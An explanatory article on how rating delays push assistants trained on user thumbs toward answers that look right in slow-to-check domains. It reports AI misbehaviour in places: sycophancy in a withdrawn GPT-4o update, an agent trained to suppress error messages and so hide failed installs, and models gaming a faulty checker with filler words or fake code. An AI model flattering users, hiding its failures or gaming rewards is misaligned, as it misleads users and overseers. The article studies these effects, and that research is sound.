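# How Feedback Latency Biases Learning from User Ratings Toward Fast-Verifiable Domains

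## How user ratings become a training signal

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that generates text, trained to answer questions and carry out requests. Part of that training relies on people's judgments of its answers. Some of these judgments come from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer or pick the better of two answers. They usually click within moments of reading. By then, someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula has often pasted it in and seen whether it works, but someone who asked whether to accept a settlement offer may not find out for months, if ever, whether the advice was good.

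Feedback latency is the time between receiving an answer and being able to learn whether it was right or useful. When that time is long, an early rating can reflect only how right the answer looked. A model trained on user ratings may therefore become more accurate in fields where users can check answers quickly, but only more convincing in fields where they can't. Whether this happens depends partly on how training uses the ratings to change the model.

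### From a prompt to an updated assistant

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model receives scores for its own responses rather than better answers to copy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post by OpenAI, describes the company's version of this process: OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

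A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers a human judge would prefer. They usually train it on comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect choices because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

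To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

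Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives the leader about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its reading of the prompt and answer into a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all the comparisons. If the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by a point, the loss is about 1.31, and the adjustment is larger.

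Neither formula has a term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If raters tend to prefer a confident error to a hesitant correct answer, a reward model that fits their choices well will score the confident error higher.

Developers then train the assistant to score well on the reward model, which stands in for users' ratings. The simplest method samples several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the assistant on it. More complex methods raise or lower the probability of every sampled answer according to its score. Many versions add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because an assistant trained heavily to raise its score will learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

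OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the template around the time of ChatGPT's release, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. In a deployed product, the process repeats, with users' reactions to each updated assistant feeding the next round of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta system for chatting with AI characters, built this way between January 2024 and April 2025.

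### What to do with a single thumb

A thumbs-up does not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, since there is one answer and no rival. Developers therefore put a different question to the reward model: how likely is this answer, at this point in this conversation, to get a thumbs-up? That is a yes-or-no prediction, with the standard loss for such predictions (binary cross-entropy):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\, s \log \sigma(u) + (1 - s) \log(1 - \sigma(u)) \,\right]$$

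Here $u$ is the model's score for the answer, and $s$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned "Love" reactions into a training signal at Meta. These are hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer by pressing and holding it. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, and over-sampled answers with hearts until they made up a tenth of the set. Every answer without a heart was labeled 0, so an answer got the same label whether it annoyed its reader or the reader just didn't bother to react.

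Han and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained without the second answer. They took a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if the rater had accepted it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the intact pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This result supports the mathematics of training on single labels more than it supports using real thumbs ratings, because the labels still came from raters who had compared two answers to the same prompt and had to judge every pair. Users rate an answer without comparing it to another, and they can choose not to rate it at all.

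Nie and colleagues saw this difference in production, where the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied widely between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict thumbs fairly well from the kind of conversation, regardless of the answer's quality. Paired data prevents this because both answers share a prompt, so anything the prompt alone contributes to the score cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Their thumbs models also picked up the user's mood from earlier turns. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that came later, which trained the models to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The team decided against using these models directly as a reinforcement learning reward and instead used them to help rank sampled answers before fine-tuning.

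Han and colleagues found that Meta's model trained on heart reactions was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, a limitation that bears more directly on latency. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

Lambert notes that some algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, train the assistant directly on single positive or negative labels, without a reward model.

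### Users and annotators

Most published research on human feedback is about annotator preferences, which are paid raters' choices between two answers to a prompt they usually didn't write. A user rating is a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or score from the person who wrote the prompt. Discussions of "human feedback" often conflate the two, although paid raters and users are in very different positions.

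Users ask a question because they want the answer, while annotators rate replies because it is their job. Nie and colleagues used two annotation formats. In one, annotators read a finished conversation and judged its last reply. In the other, they chatted with the character themselves, though still as a job. Users also know things that an annotator can't learn from the transcript, such as what their doctor said last year or which clause the landlord crossed out.

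Annotators put more effort into rating than users do. At Meta they answered structured questions about each reply, ranked alternatives and sometimes rewrote bad ones under written guidelines. A user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a second, usually in the middle of doing something else. Unlike annotators, who move on to the next item, users then live with the results of any advice they followed.

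Neither users nor expert annotators are clearly the better raters. Han and colleagues argue for users because expert annotators working from a rulebook may not share the priorities of the people the product is for. But Lambert reports an open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers at all. The concern is sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

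Annotators are also an imperfect standard. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which reply in each pair was more engaging, a question on which disagreement is to be expected. The researchers' reward models matched a randomly chosen annotator about 60% of the time, and about 71% of the time on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

The most important difference for feedback latency is that only the user is in a position to learn whether the advice worked. A user rating could therefore, in principle, contain information that no annotator has, but only if the user gives it after finding out. An annotator judging a legal or medical answer may have time to look things up, but will almost never see the outcome, however long they take. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, that most preference datasets capture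 short-term preferences. That is a problem for both user ratings and annotator judgments.

### How few answers get a rating

Few published figures show how often users rate responses, and all of them are low. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, covering 372 professional developers who had each made more than ten requests. The developers left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to developers lacking the motivation to interrupt their work. The same developers showed their opinions far more often in what they typed next, where an automated sentiment check found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative.

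At Meta, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. A heart is a rarer and warmer gesture than a thumb, so this rate is not directly comparable to the rate for thumbs. Han and colleagues found that hearts clustered in recommendations, personal writing and what they call AI bonding, and that users often gave them to end a conversation warmly. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people give chat systems so little useful feedback, cites earlier work showing that thumbs and short replies are noisy, sparse and skewed toward crude accept-or-reject judgments.

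It is harder to establish who the raters are. The Google figures cover software developers, who can often run the code they receive, but not people asking for medical or financial advice. The mix of raters can also change. Sharma and colleagues found a trend in a year of feedback from Claude users and listed a shift in who was giving feedback as one possible explanation. When only one answer in several hundred is rated, a modest change in who rates could move the average even if the answers stay the same.

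Companies also have other signals. Some products show a user two answers and ask which is better, which produces a proper preference pair from the person who asked the question. Lambert notes that whether these choices are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application. The Meta character system also used a model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. This signal provides far more data than thumbs ratings, but by design it excludes later outcomes.

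### Mixing reward signals

For some tasks, developers can replace human judgment with a verifiable reward, which an automatic check computes. Lambert gives the example of asking for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, small programs that run the model's solution on inputs with known outputs. The method needs no reward model, and it gives the assistant much less opportunity to earn reward for answers that only sound right. It drove the rise of "reasoning" models from late 2024 on, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. It works best in mathematics, programming and instructions that a program can check, such as starting every sentence with the letter g, but no such check exists for questions like whether a tenant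 should sign a lease.

Production training combines several of these sources. In explaining its April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its training signals are meant to capture, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. It also wrote that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the model's behavior. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic.

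Han and colleagues published a rare direct test of the weights. They trained three versions of a model, keeping the weights on the helpfulness and safety rewards learned from annotators at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying only the weight on the heart-based reward. They then gave each version to a different group of real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts from users | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations |
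|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Users gave more hearts as the weight rose, but the helpfulness score fell by about 4% and then 16%. That score comes from another reward model, so the drop means the answers moved away from what annotators liked, not necessarily that they became less accurate. Ratings can be rare and still visibly change an assistant, as this signal did once a reward model had generalized it from one message in a thousand to every answer.

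The makers of the most capable commercial assistants have not released their full training recipes, so outsiders cannot say what share of the reward for a medical or legal answer comes from user ratings. Sharma and colleagues write that training now goes well beyond human feedback and includes a good deal of synthetic data, but that human feedback remains central. Lambert describes recipes that have grown steadily more mixed. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. The recipes for several open models from 2026, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, are even more mixed, because their developers train around ten specialist models and then have a single model learn from all of them.

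## What feedback latency is, and what it is often confused with

A user can check an answer, for instance by looking up a source or asking someone who knows, or can act on it and see what happens. Feedback latency is short if either method quickly shows whether the answer is right. An accountant may spot a mistaken tax deduction on reading it, while a client who knows no tax law may have to wait a year for the tax office to object, so the same answer has a different latency for each of them.

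What matters for training is whether the user learns the truth before rating. The check rate, $c$, is the share of ratings that users give after learning whether the answer was right. If $L$ is the latency and $D$ is the delay between receiving an answer and rating it, then

$$c \le P(L \le D)$$

because nobody can have learned something before it was possible to learn it. Suppose 100 people rate a recipe, 90 of them on reading it and 10 after dinner. The check rate is at most 0.1. If the app asked all 100 the next morning, after they had cooked it, the check rate could approach 1, although the cooking takes as long as before. Asking the next morning would do almost nothing for 100 people who had rated a clause in a lease.

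The two sides of the formula can also differ because people often don't check answers they could check, so a low check rate is not in itself evidence of long latency. The check rate is also hard to measure from click logs, which record when a user rated an answer but not what the user knew at the time. Estimating $c$ therefore requires further evidence, such as whether a programmer ran the code before rating the answer.

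### Other reasons for not knowing

If latency is the only obstacle, developers can fix the problem by asking for the rating later, but raters also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with time.

Feedback latency is often confused with lack of expertise. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) examine markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. They note that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This would fit with informed patients turning down surgery they don't need, though doctors' families may also just be healthier.

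Waiting for the result of an answer can let users rate it without the expertise they would otherwise need. For example, a user can see that a spreadsheet formula returned an error without understanding the formula. But if the result takes training to interpret, as many medical scans do, a later rating from the same person will be little better than an early one. An expert could often judge the answer immediately, which is the argument for expert labels.

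Checking also takes effort, and a rater may decide not to bother. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the familiar advice that car owners should ask the mechanic to put any replaced part in the trunk, which is an easy way to confirm that something was replaced. Checking AI advice is usually more work. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI models. A minority compared the answers of several models, and some posted the advice to an online community for evaluation before acting on it. Others acted on advice simply because it read like a lawyer's work and reassured them. Reddit users may not be typical of people with legal problems, and comparing models can't catch an error that all the models make. But the study describes people acting on advice that they could have tried to check. Someone who doesn't look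 up a statute today probably won't look it up next month either, so waiting helps only if they learn the outcome without having to seek it out.

Some outcomes never reach the rater. Hogarth (2002) notes in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* that taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternatives would have led to. Someone who accepts a settlement on an assistant's advice will never know what a court would have awarded. Other outcomes happen where the rater can't see them. A user who gets help with a condolence letter rarely finds out how the family took it. In the formula above, $L$ is infinite in these cases, so surveying the rater later won't reveal the outcome.

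Finally, a user may see the outcome and still be unable to trace it to the advice. Emons gives three examples in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*. New brake shoes work just as well if the old ones were fine, a patient gets on equally well after losing a healthy appendix, and a wisdom tooth can start to hurt although it was in perfect condition at the last checkup. So a good result doesn't prove that the advice was needed, and a bad one doesn't prove that it was wrong. Waiting longer seldom helps a single user identify the cause, but a developer sometimes could by comparing many similar users who had received different advice.

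### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify what buyers purchase by whether and when they can judge it. Nelson introduced the distinction between search and experience qualities in 1970 and later restated it in *Advertising as Information*. A buyer can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before purchase, but discovers experience qualities, such as the taste of canned tuna, only afterwards. Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repairs as a typical example. Schwarz's lecture slides, *Credence Goods* (2020), quote their description of a customer who "can evaluate only the results and not the procedure."

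Nelson's terms apply to qualities, and a product or an assistant's answer can have several kinds. An answer's tone is a search quality, whether its formula works is an experience quality, and whether the medical scan it recommends is necessary is a credence quality. A thumbs-up is a single rating of all three.

Latency fits best under experience qualities, but Nelson distinguishes only between what buyers can judge before purchase and what they can judge after it, regardless of how long after. A buyer learns how tuna tastes at lunch, but may need thirty years to learn whether a pension plan was good. Nelson argues that buyers' main power over sellers of experience goods is to refuse to buy again, and this works for tuna because buyers have eaten it by the time they choose again. A user who rates advice right after reading it is in effect rating it before seeing its results.

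Nelson's account also includes the effort of checking. Shoppers pay to travel to the store before they discover that a dress falls short of its advertisement, so a seller can gain by exaggerating, up to the cost of the trip. An error in an AI answer can go unnoticed for a similar reason, if finding it would take more effort than the user thinks it is worth.

The remaining obstacles fall under the term "credence goods", which economists define in two ways. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use it for a good or service where an expert knows more about the quality a consumer needs than the consumer does. Schwarz also lists a stricter definition, in which the qualities stay unobservable even after consumption. A consumer's lack of expertise satisfies the looser definition, while the stricter one requires that the outcome never becomes visible or never settles the question. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020)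 write that the expert's advantage often persists after the consumer has received the service. Where it doesn't, the consumer only has to wait to judge the quality.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also point out that a customer can see whether a problem remains but, if it is gone, can't tell whether the treatment was right or more than was needed. Later ratings should therefore be more reliable at catching advice that did too little than advice that did too much. For example, a user who hires a lawyer on an assistant's advice may win the dispute and give the assistant a thumbs-up, even though one polite letter would have settled it.

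Schwarz summarizes a laboratory experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 936 participants played either experts or customers who couldn't diagnose their own problem. Customers seemed to care mostly about whether the treatment had been sufficient. After a sufficient treatment, 57% traded again in the next round, compared with 32% after an insufficient one. Making experts liable for insufficient treatment made the market more efficient. Letting customers verify which treatment they had received had no effect, perhaps because they still couldn't tell whether they had needed it.

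The analogy with this literature holds only for the customer's side. The literature is largely about sellers who knowingly commit fraud, whereas an assistant trained on ratings could mislead people without any such knowledge or motive, because training favored the answers that people liked.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In psychology, Hogarth asked when people should trust their intuition. He distinguished kind learning environments, where people get "timely and veridical feedback" on their judgments, from wicked ones, where they don't. Timeliness and accuracy are separate requirements, and long latency violates only timeliness.

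Misleading feedback can do more damage than no feedback. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He believed that the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting typhoid. His predictions were always right because he was infecting the patients with his hands. He had to wait for each result, and each one made him more confident in a false theory.

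Hogarth and colleagues define the two environments by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply what they learned. Their example is a manager who hires people based on a test score. The environment is kind if past scores predict performance among new applicants, apart from random error, and wicked if the mismatch is systematic. The manager may never see how rejected applicants would have done, or may give new hires excellent mentors and credit the test for their success. In the worst case, the manager judges by something unrelated to performance, such as physical appearance.

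For user ratings, the learning setting is the moment of the click, but the setting that matters is what happens to the user afterwards. Ratings leave out outcomes that haven't happened yet, just as the manager's records leave out the rejected applicants. A larger sample reduces random error but may do nothing to close this systematic gap, because a million users who all rate too early leave out the same information as a thousand.

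The framework deals with the information available to a learner. Hogarth and colleagues attribute errors in a kind environment to the person, so the framework mostly leaves out a rater's lack of expertise or reluctance to check. The two sets of terms overlap with the five obstacles as follows.

| Obstacle | In the economists' terms | In Hogarth's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback latency | Experience quality, rated before the user has experienced it | Wicked: feedback is not timely |
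| Lack of expertise | Credence good, on the looser definition | A limit of the person |
| Effort of checking | Search quality that is costly to inspect | A limit of the person |
| Outcome never observed | Credence good, on the stricter definition | Wicked: feedback is missing |
| Outcome not traceable to the answer | Credence good: the result is visible, but not whether the advice was right | Wicked: feedback can mislead |

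Neither set of terms isolates latency. The economists' terms don't depend on how long the buyer waits, and "wicked" applies whether feedback is late, false or absent. We therefore can't tell whether later ratings would help just from knowing that medical advice is a credence good or that medicine is a wicked environment.

### Hard cases

Most real requests involve more than one obstacle. The table assumes an ordinary user who rates the answer soon after receiving it and tries it first only if that is quick.

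| Answer | What the user can tell when rating | What stays unknown, and why | Would waiting help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that runs but is insecure | It runs | Whether an attacker could exploit it (expertise, effort) | Only if someone attacks and the owner notices |
| Recipe | It looks good and the ingredients are in the house | How it tastes (latency) | Yes, by a few hours |
| Contract clause | It reads like a lawyer's work | Whether it would hold up (expertise, effort, often no outcome) | Only if a dispute tests it |
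| Diagnosis | It fits the symptoms described | Whether it is correct (latency, expertise, tracing) | Partly: a later test may settle it, but recovery alone may not |
| Investment tip | The reasoning sounds convincing | The return (latency), and whether it came from judgment or luck (tracing) | For the return, yes |
| Advice to end a relationship | It matches how the user feels | How staying would have gone (never observed) | Hardly: the user learns about only one path |
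| Joke | It is funny, or it isn't | Almost nothing | No need |

The recipe is the example in the table that most clearly isolates latency. Users can check a recipe fairly quickly by cooking it, but they click a rating even sooner, when they read it.

Even professionals may not learn how a diagnosis turned out. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's comparison of a meteorologist with an emergency-room physician. The meteorologist soon sees whether each forecast was right, and forecasts don't change the weather. The physician sees how patients respond to immediate treatment but rarely learns what became of them, since they go home or move to other departments. The treatment also affects the response the physician learns from. A doctor's judgment of an AI diagnosis may therefore rest on years of training but rather little feedback about long-term results.

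A developer who asked users a year later how their investments had turned out, as with the investment tip, would get biased results if the people who had lost money had stopped using the assistant. Hogarth and colleagues note that mutual fund companies drop poorly performing funds, so anyone who looks only at the surviving funds overestimates past returns in a similar way.

For a joke, the rating is nearly the same as the outcome. If the user laughed, the joke worked, and nothing that happens later will show otherwise. The check rate is close to 1, and an immediate thumbs-up is about as good a measure as possible. This fits Han and colleagues' conclusion that hearts at Meta were probably useful only for tone and style. But if the joke is for a wedding speech, the user won't know whether it worked until the wedding.

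Whole fields are hard to sort into fast and slow, as the insecure code illustrates. A user who runs a new login page knows within seconds that it works, but may not learn for years, if ever, that it lets strangers read the customer database. The check rate is near 1 for whether the code runs and near 0 for whether it is safe, yet the user gives a single thumbs-up for both. An automatic test that checks only whether the login succeeds also misses the security flaw. Medicine, in turn, includes some advice that users can check quickly. A user with a cramp can tell almost at once whether a suggested stretch eases it.

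Classifying tasks by domain is therefore an approximation. In a fast-verifiable domain, users normally learn the outcome before they rate the answer, while in a slow-verifiable domain they normally learn it later or never. Both labels average over many answers and over the different qualities of each answer. Comparing programming with medicine also means comparing users who differ in expertise and in their reasons for asking. Comparing whether code runs with whether it is secure would hold the users constant, although judging security takes more expertise as well as more time.

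## The argument, premise by premise

The argument that early ratings favor fast-verifiable domains has four premises:

1. In some domains, users usually rate an answer before they learn whether it was right.
2. Users who rate without checking reward plausibility, meaning how right an answer looks.
3. Training makes an assistant do more of whatever earns high ratings.
4. The gap between looking right and being right therefore grows wider in slow-verifiable domains than in fast ones.

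Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth. If users rate confident answers to medical questions more highly, an assistant may learn to sound just as confident about code, and then the problem would be equally bad in every domain.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show how the premises interact. Suppose an assistant can answer a question either with a confident answer that is wrong or with a hedged answer that is right. Users who have checked give the right answer a thumbs-up 95% of the time and the wrong one 5% of the time. Users who haven't checked give the confident wrong answer a thumbs-up 80% of the time and the hedged right one only 60%. With a check rate of $c$, the approval rates are

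$$\text{right: } 0.95c + 0.60(1-c) \qquad \text{wrong: } 0.05c + 0.80(1-c)$$

| Check rate | Right, hedged | Wrong, confident | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.915 | 0.125 | +0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.425 | +0.35 |
| 0.18 | 0.663 | 0.665 | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.635 | 0.725 | −0.09 |

The right answer's lead is $1.1c - 0.2$, so the order flips at a check rate of about 0.18.

Now suppose that users who haven't checked give each answer a thumbs-up 70% of the time. The right answer's lead becomes $0.9c$, which is positive whenever anyone checks. It is 0.09 at a check rate of 0.1, compared with 0.81 at a check rate of 0.9. Latency therefore weakens the signal, but can reverse it only when combined with a plausibility gap.

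How low the check rate must fall depends on the size of that gap. If checked ratings favor the right answer by $a$ and unchecked ratings favor the wrong one by $b$, the wrong answer scores higher once the check rate $c$ falls below $b/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.9$, that threshold is about 5% for a plausibility gap of 5 points and 31% for a gap of 40 points. If a third of the ratings come from people who know the truth, even the 40-point gap shrinks the right answer's lead without reversing it.

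The example also assumes that users check both answers equally often, but a hedge can prompt people to look something up. If users checked 30% of the hedged answers but only 10% of the confident ones, the right answer's approval would rise to 0.705, close to the wrong answer's 0.725.

### When users rate

The first premise is about the ratings that developers receive, which come from the few users who rate. The people who rate legal advice may include many who return to an old conversation because the landlord has paid. They would need to make up only a fifth of raters for the right answer to stay ahead in the worked example.

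It seems more likely that most people rate an answer soon after it appears, since that is when the buttons are in front of them. ChatGPT's design gives some support for this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) points out that users can give a thumbs-up to an answer based on web pages that ChatGPT has read and they haven't. This shows that people can rate without checking, but it is little evidence of how many do.

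Timestamps would help show whether users rate answers before they can check them. If nearly all ratings of legal answers arrived within a minute of the answer, hardly any could reflect an outcome, although some raters might already have known the law. A developer could also ask a sample of users, as they rate an answer, whether they have acted on it or looked anything up.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

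The second premise is easier to doubt. Correct answers often look more correct than wrong ones, even to a layperson, because errors tend to clash with something the reader already knows. Users may also learn to distrust an assistant that always sounds certain. Either effect could eliminate the plausibility gap or even make it favor correct answers, and a low check rate would then do much less harm.

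Lang and colleagues worked out how far the result depends on what raters believe about the things they can't see. Earlier theory assumed that raters saw everything. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater compares two courses of events but sees only some of each, and has to guess the rest. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a course of events $s$, $O(s)$ is the part the rater sees, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is how likely the rater then thinks it is that $s'$ really happened, the rater judges $s$ by

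$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

The rater chooses between the two with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on this apparent value. The researchers prove that standard training on unlimited such comparisons favors the way of behaving with the highest average apparent value, whatever its true value.

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software while the user reads a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When a package is missing from the log, the user has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation. If the user thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide its errors. In simulations, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing the package openly at exactly the level of the user's suspicion the theory predicted.

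The main theorem covers cases where no behavior both looks best to raters and is truly best. The behavior that training favors must then have at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better because it leads raters to overestimate it more than they would the truly best behavior. In "overjustification", it leads raters to underestimate it less, but does worse work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was good, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

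The result was meant for work that an AI system does in the background, but the mathematics also fits latency. An outcome that arrives after the rating is one of the events the rater can't see, so $G_{\text{obs}}$ becomes the answer's value as the rater foresees it, and $G$ becomes its value in hindsight. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the result to evaluators who lack the time and capacity to assess everything an agent did.

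The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that comparison data is unlimited, and that the developer's algorithm treats the rater as having seen everything. It also assumes a single rater with fixed values who averages sensibly over what might have happened, which Lang and colleagues regard as optimistic because real people reason worse.

The second premise depends most on the assumption that raters don't know how the assistant behaves in general. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between apparent and true value disappears, on average, if raters know exactly how the assistant behaves and reason perfectly about it, a case the researchers call unrealistic. Such raters wouldn't need to see any outcomes, because they could work out how good the assistant's advice usually is. But they still couldn't tell two equally convincing answers apart,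 so their ratings would be accurate on average without showing which answers to reinforce.

Real users probably fall somewhere between this ideal and complete trust. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study that people's beliefs about an AI agent's abilities affect which behavior they prefer. So users may well mark down a confident answer about tax law if they think the assistant is bad at tax law. But too much suspicion also causes problems. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a user who suspects that a silent log means skipped work ends up training the agent to write long logs that the user doesn't want to read.

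Researchers could test the second premise by showing people right and wrong answers written with equal confidence, then varying the confidence and measuring how much the ratings depend on correctness and how much on confidence. The premise is false if ratings given without checking the answers depend mostly on correctness.

### Only differences between answers count

The third premise is that training increases whatever ratings follow. But it doesn't respond to the average level of the ratings in a domain. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt and each gets a score $r_i$. The algorithm then compares each score with the average for that prompt:

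$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose people who ask about symptoms are worried and give a thumbs-up 20 percentage points less often than other users, whatever the answer. Every score for a medical prompt drops by 0.2, and so does the average, so $A_i$ stays the same. Low ratings for medicine as a whole therefore don't change which answers training favors. Training favors a wrong answer to a medical question over a right one when the wrong answer scores higher.

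In the worked example at a check rate of 0.1, a group split evenly between the right and wrong answers has an average score of 0.68. The right answer scores 0.045 below that average and the wrong one 0.045 above it. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a related weakness. The group-average baseline compares answers with each other rather than with a standard of correctness, so if all eight answers in a group are wrong, training still reinforces the most convincing ones.

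When scores are divided by their standard deviation (std), the smaller lead caused by latency does not by itself weaken the training signal. If a reward model gives only the two scores in the example, in equal numbers, the division turns them into +1 and −1 whether the lead was 0.79 or 0.09, so both leads would push training equally hard. In practice, scores also vary with length, tone and the reward model's own mistakes, and this variation can easily obscure a lead of 0.09.

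A domain's average rating does matter for some methods that have no per-prompt baseline. For example, a developer who fine-tunes an assistant on every answer that got a thumbs-up will collect more examples from domains where users rate generously.

### Noise slows training, bias can reverse it

The right answer's lead in the worked example has a name in statistics, Youden's index, usually written $J$. It is the probability of approving a right answer minus the probability of approving a wrong one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that its sign decides which way GRPO moves. In the simplest version of their model, the share $p$ of wrong answers changes over time as

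$$\dot{p} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and if it is negative, they take over. Noise that leaves $J$ positive affects only the speed. At $J = 0.5$, for example, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

Rad and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve Python problems. They ran unit tests on each program and then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

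| $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no errors) | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 14.6% to 16.0% |
| 0 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.16% |

The last row is very close to the worked example at a check rate of 0.1, where $J$ is −0.09. A slightly misleading reward destroyed almost all of the model's ability. This setup is harsher than real training on user ratings, because the model had no other reward and nothing held it near its starting point. Rad and colleagues calculate that with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training settles at a fixed share of wrong answers. The penalty limits the damage, but when $J$ is negative, the share of wrong answers is still higher than before training.

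Other studies mostly agree that random errors do limited harm. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and conclude that random errors mainly slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that a sixth to a third of preference labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal halved. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary paired comparisons barely changed, so a developer tracking only that accuracy could miss the weaker signal.

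Plausibility is a different kind of error because the assistant can learn to produce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors by training models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still reasoned mostly correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker.

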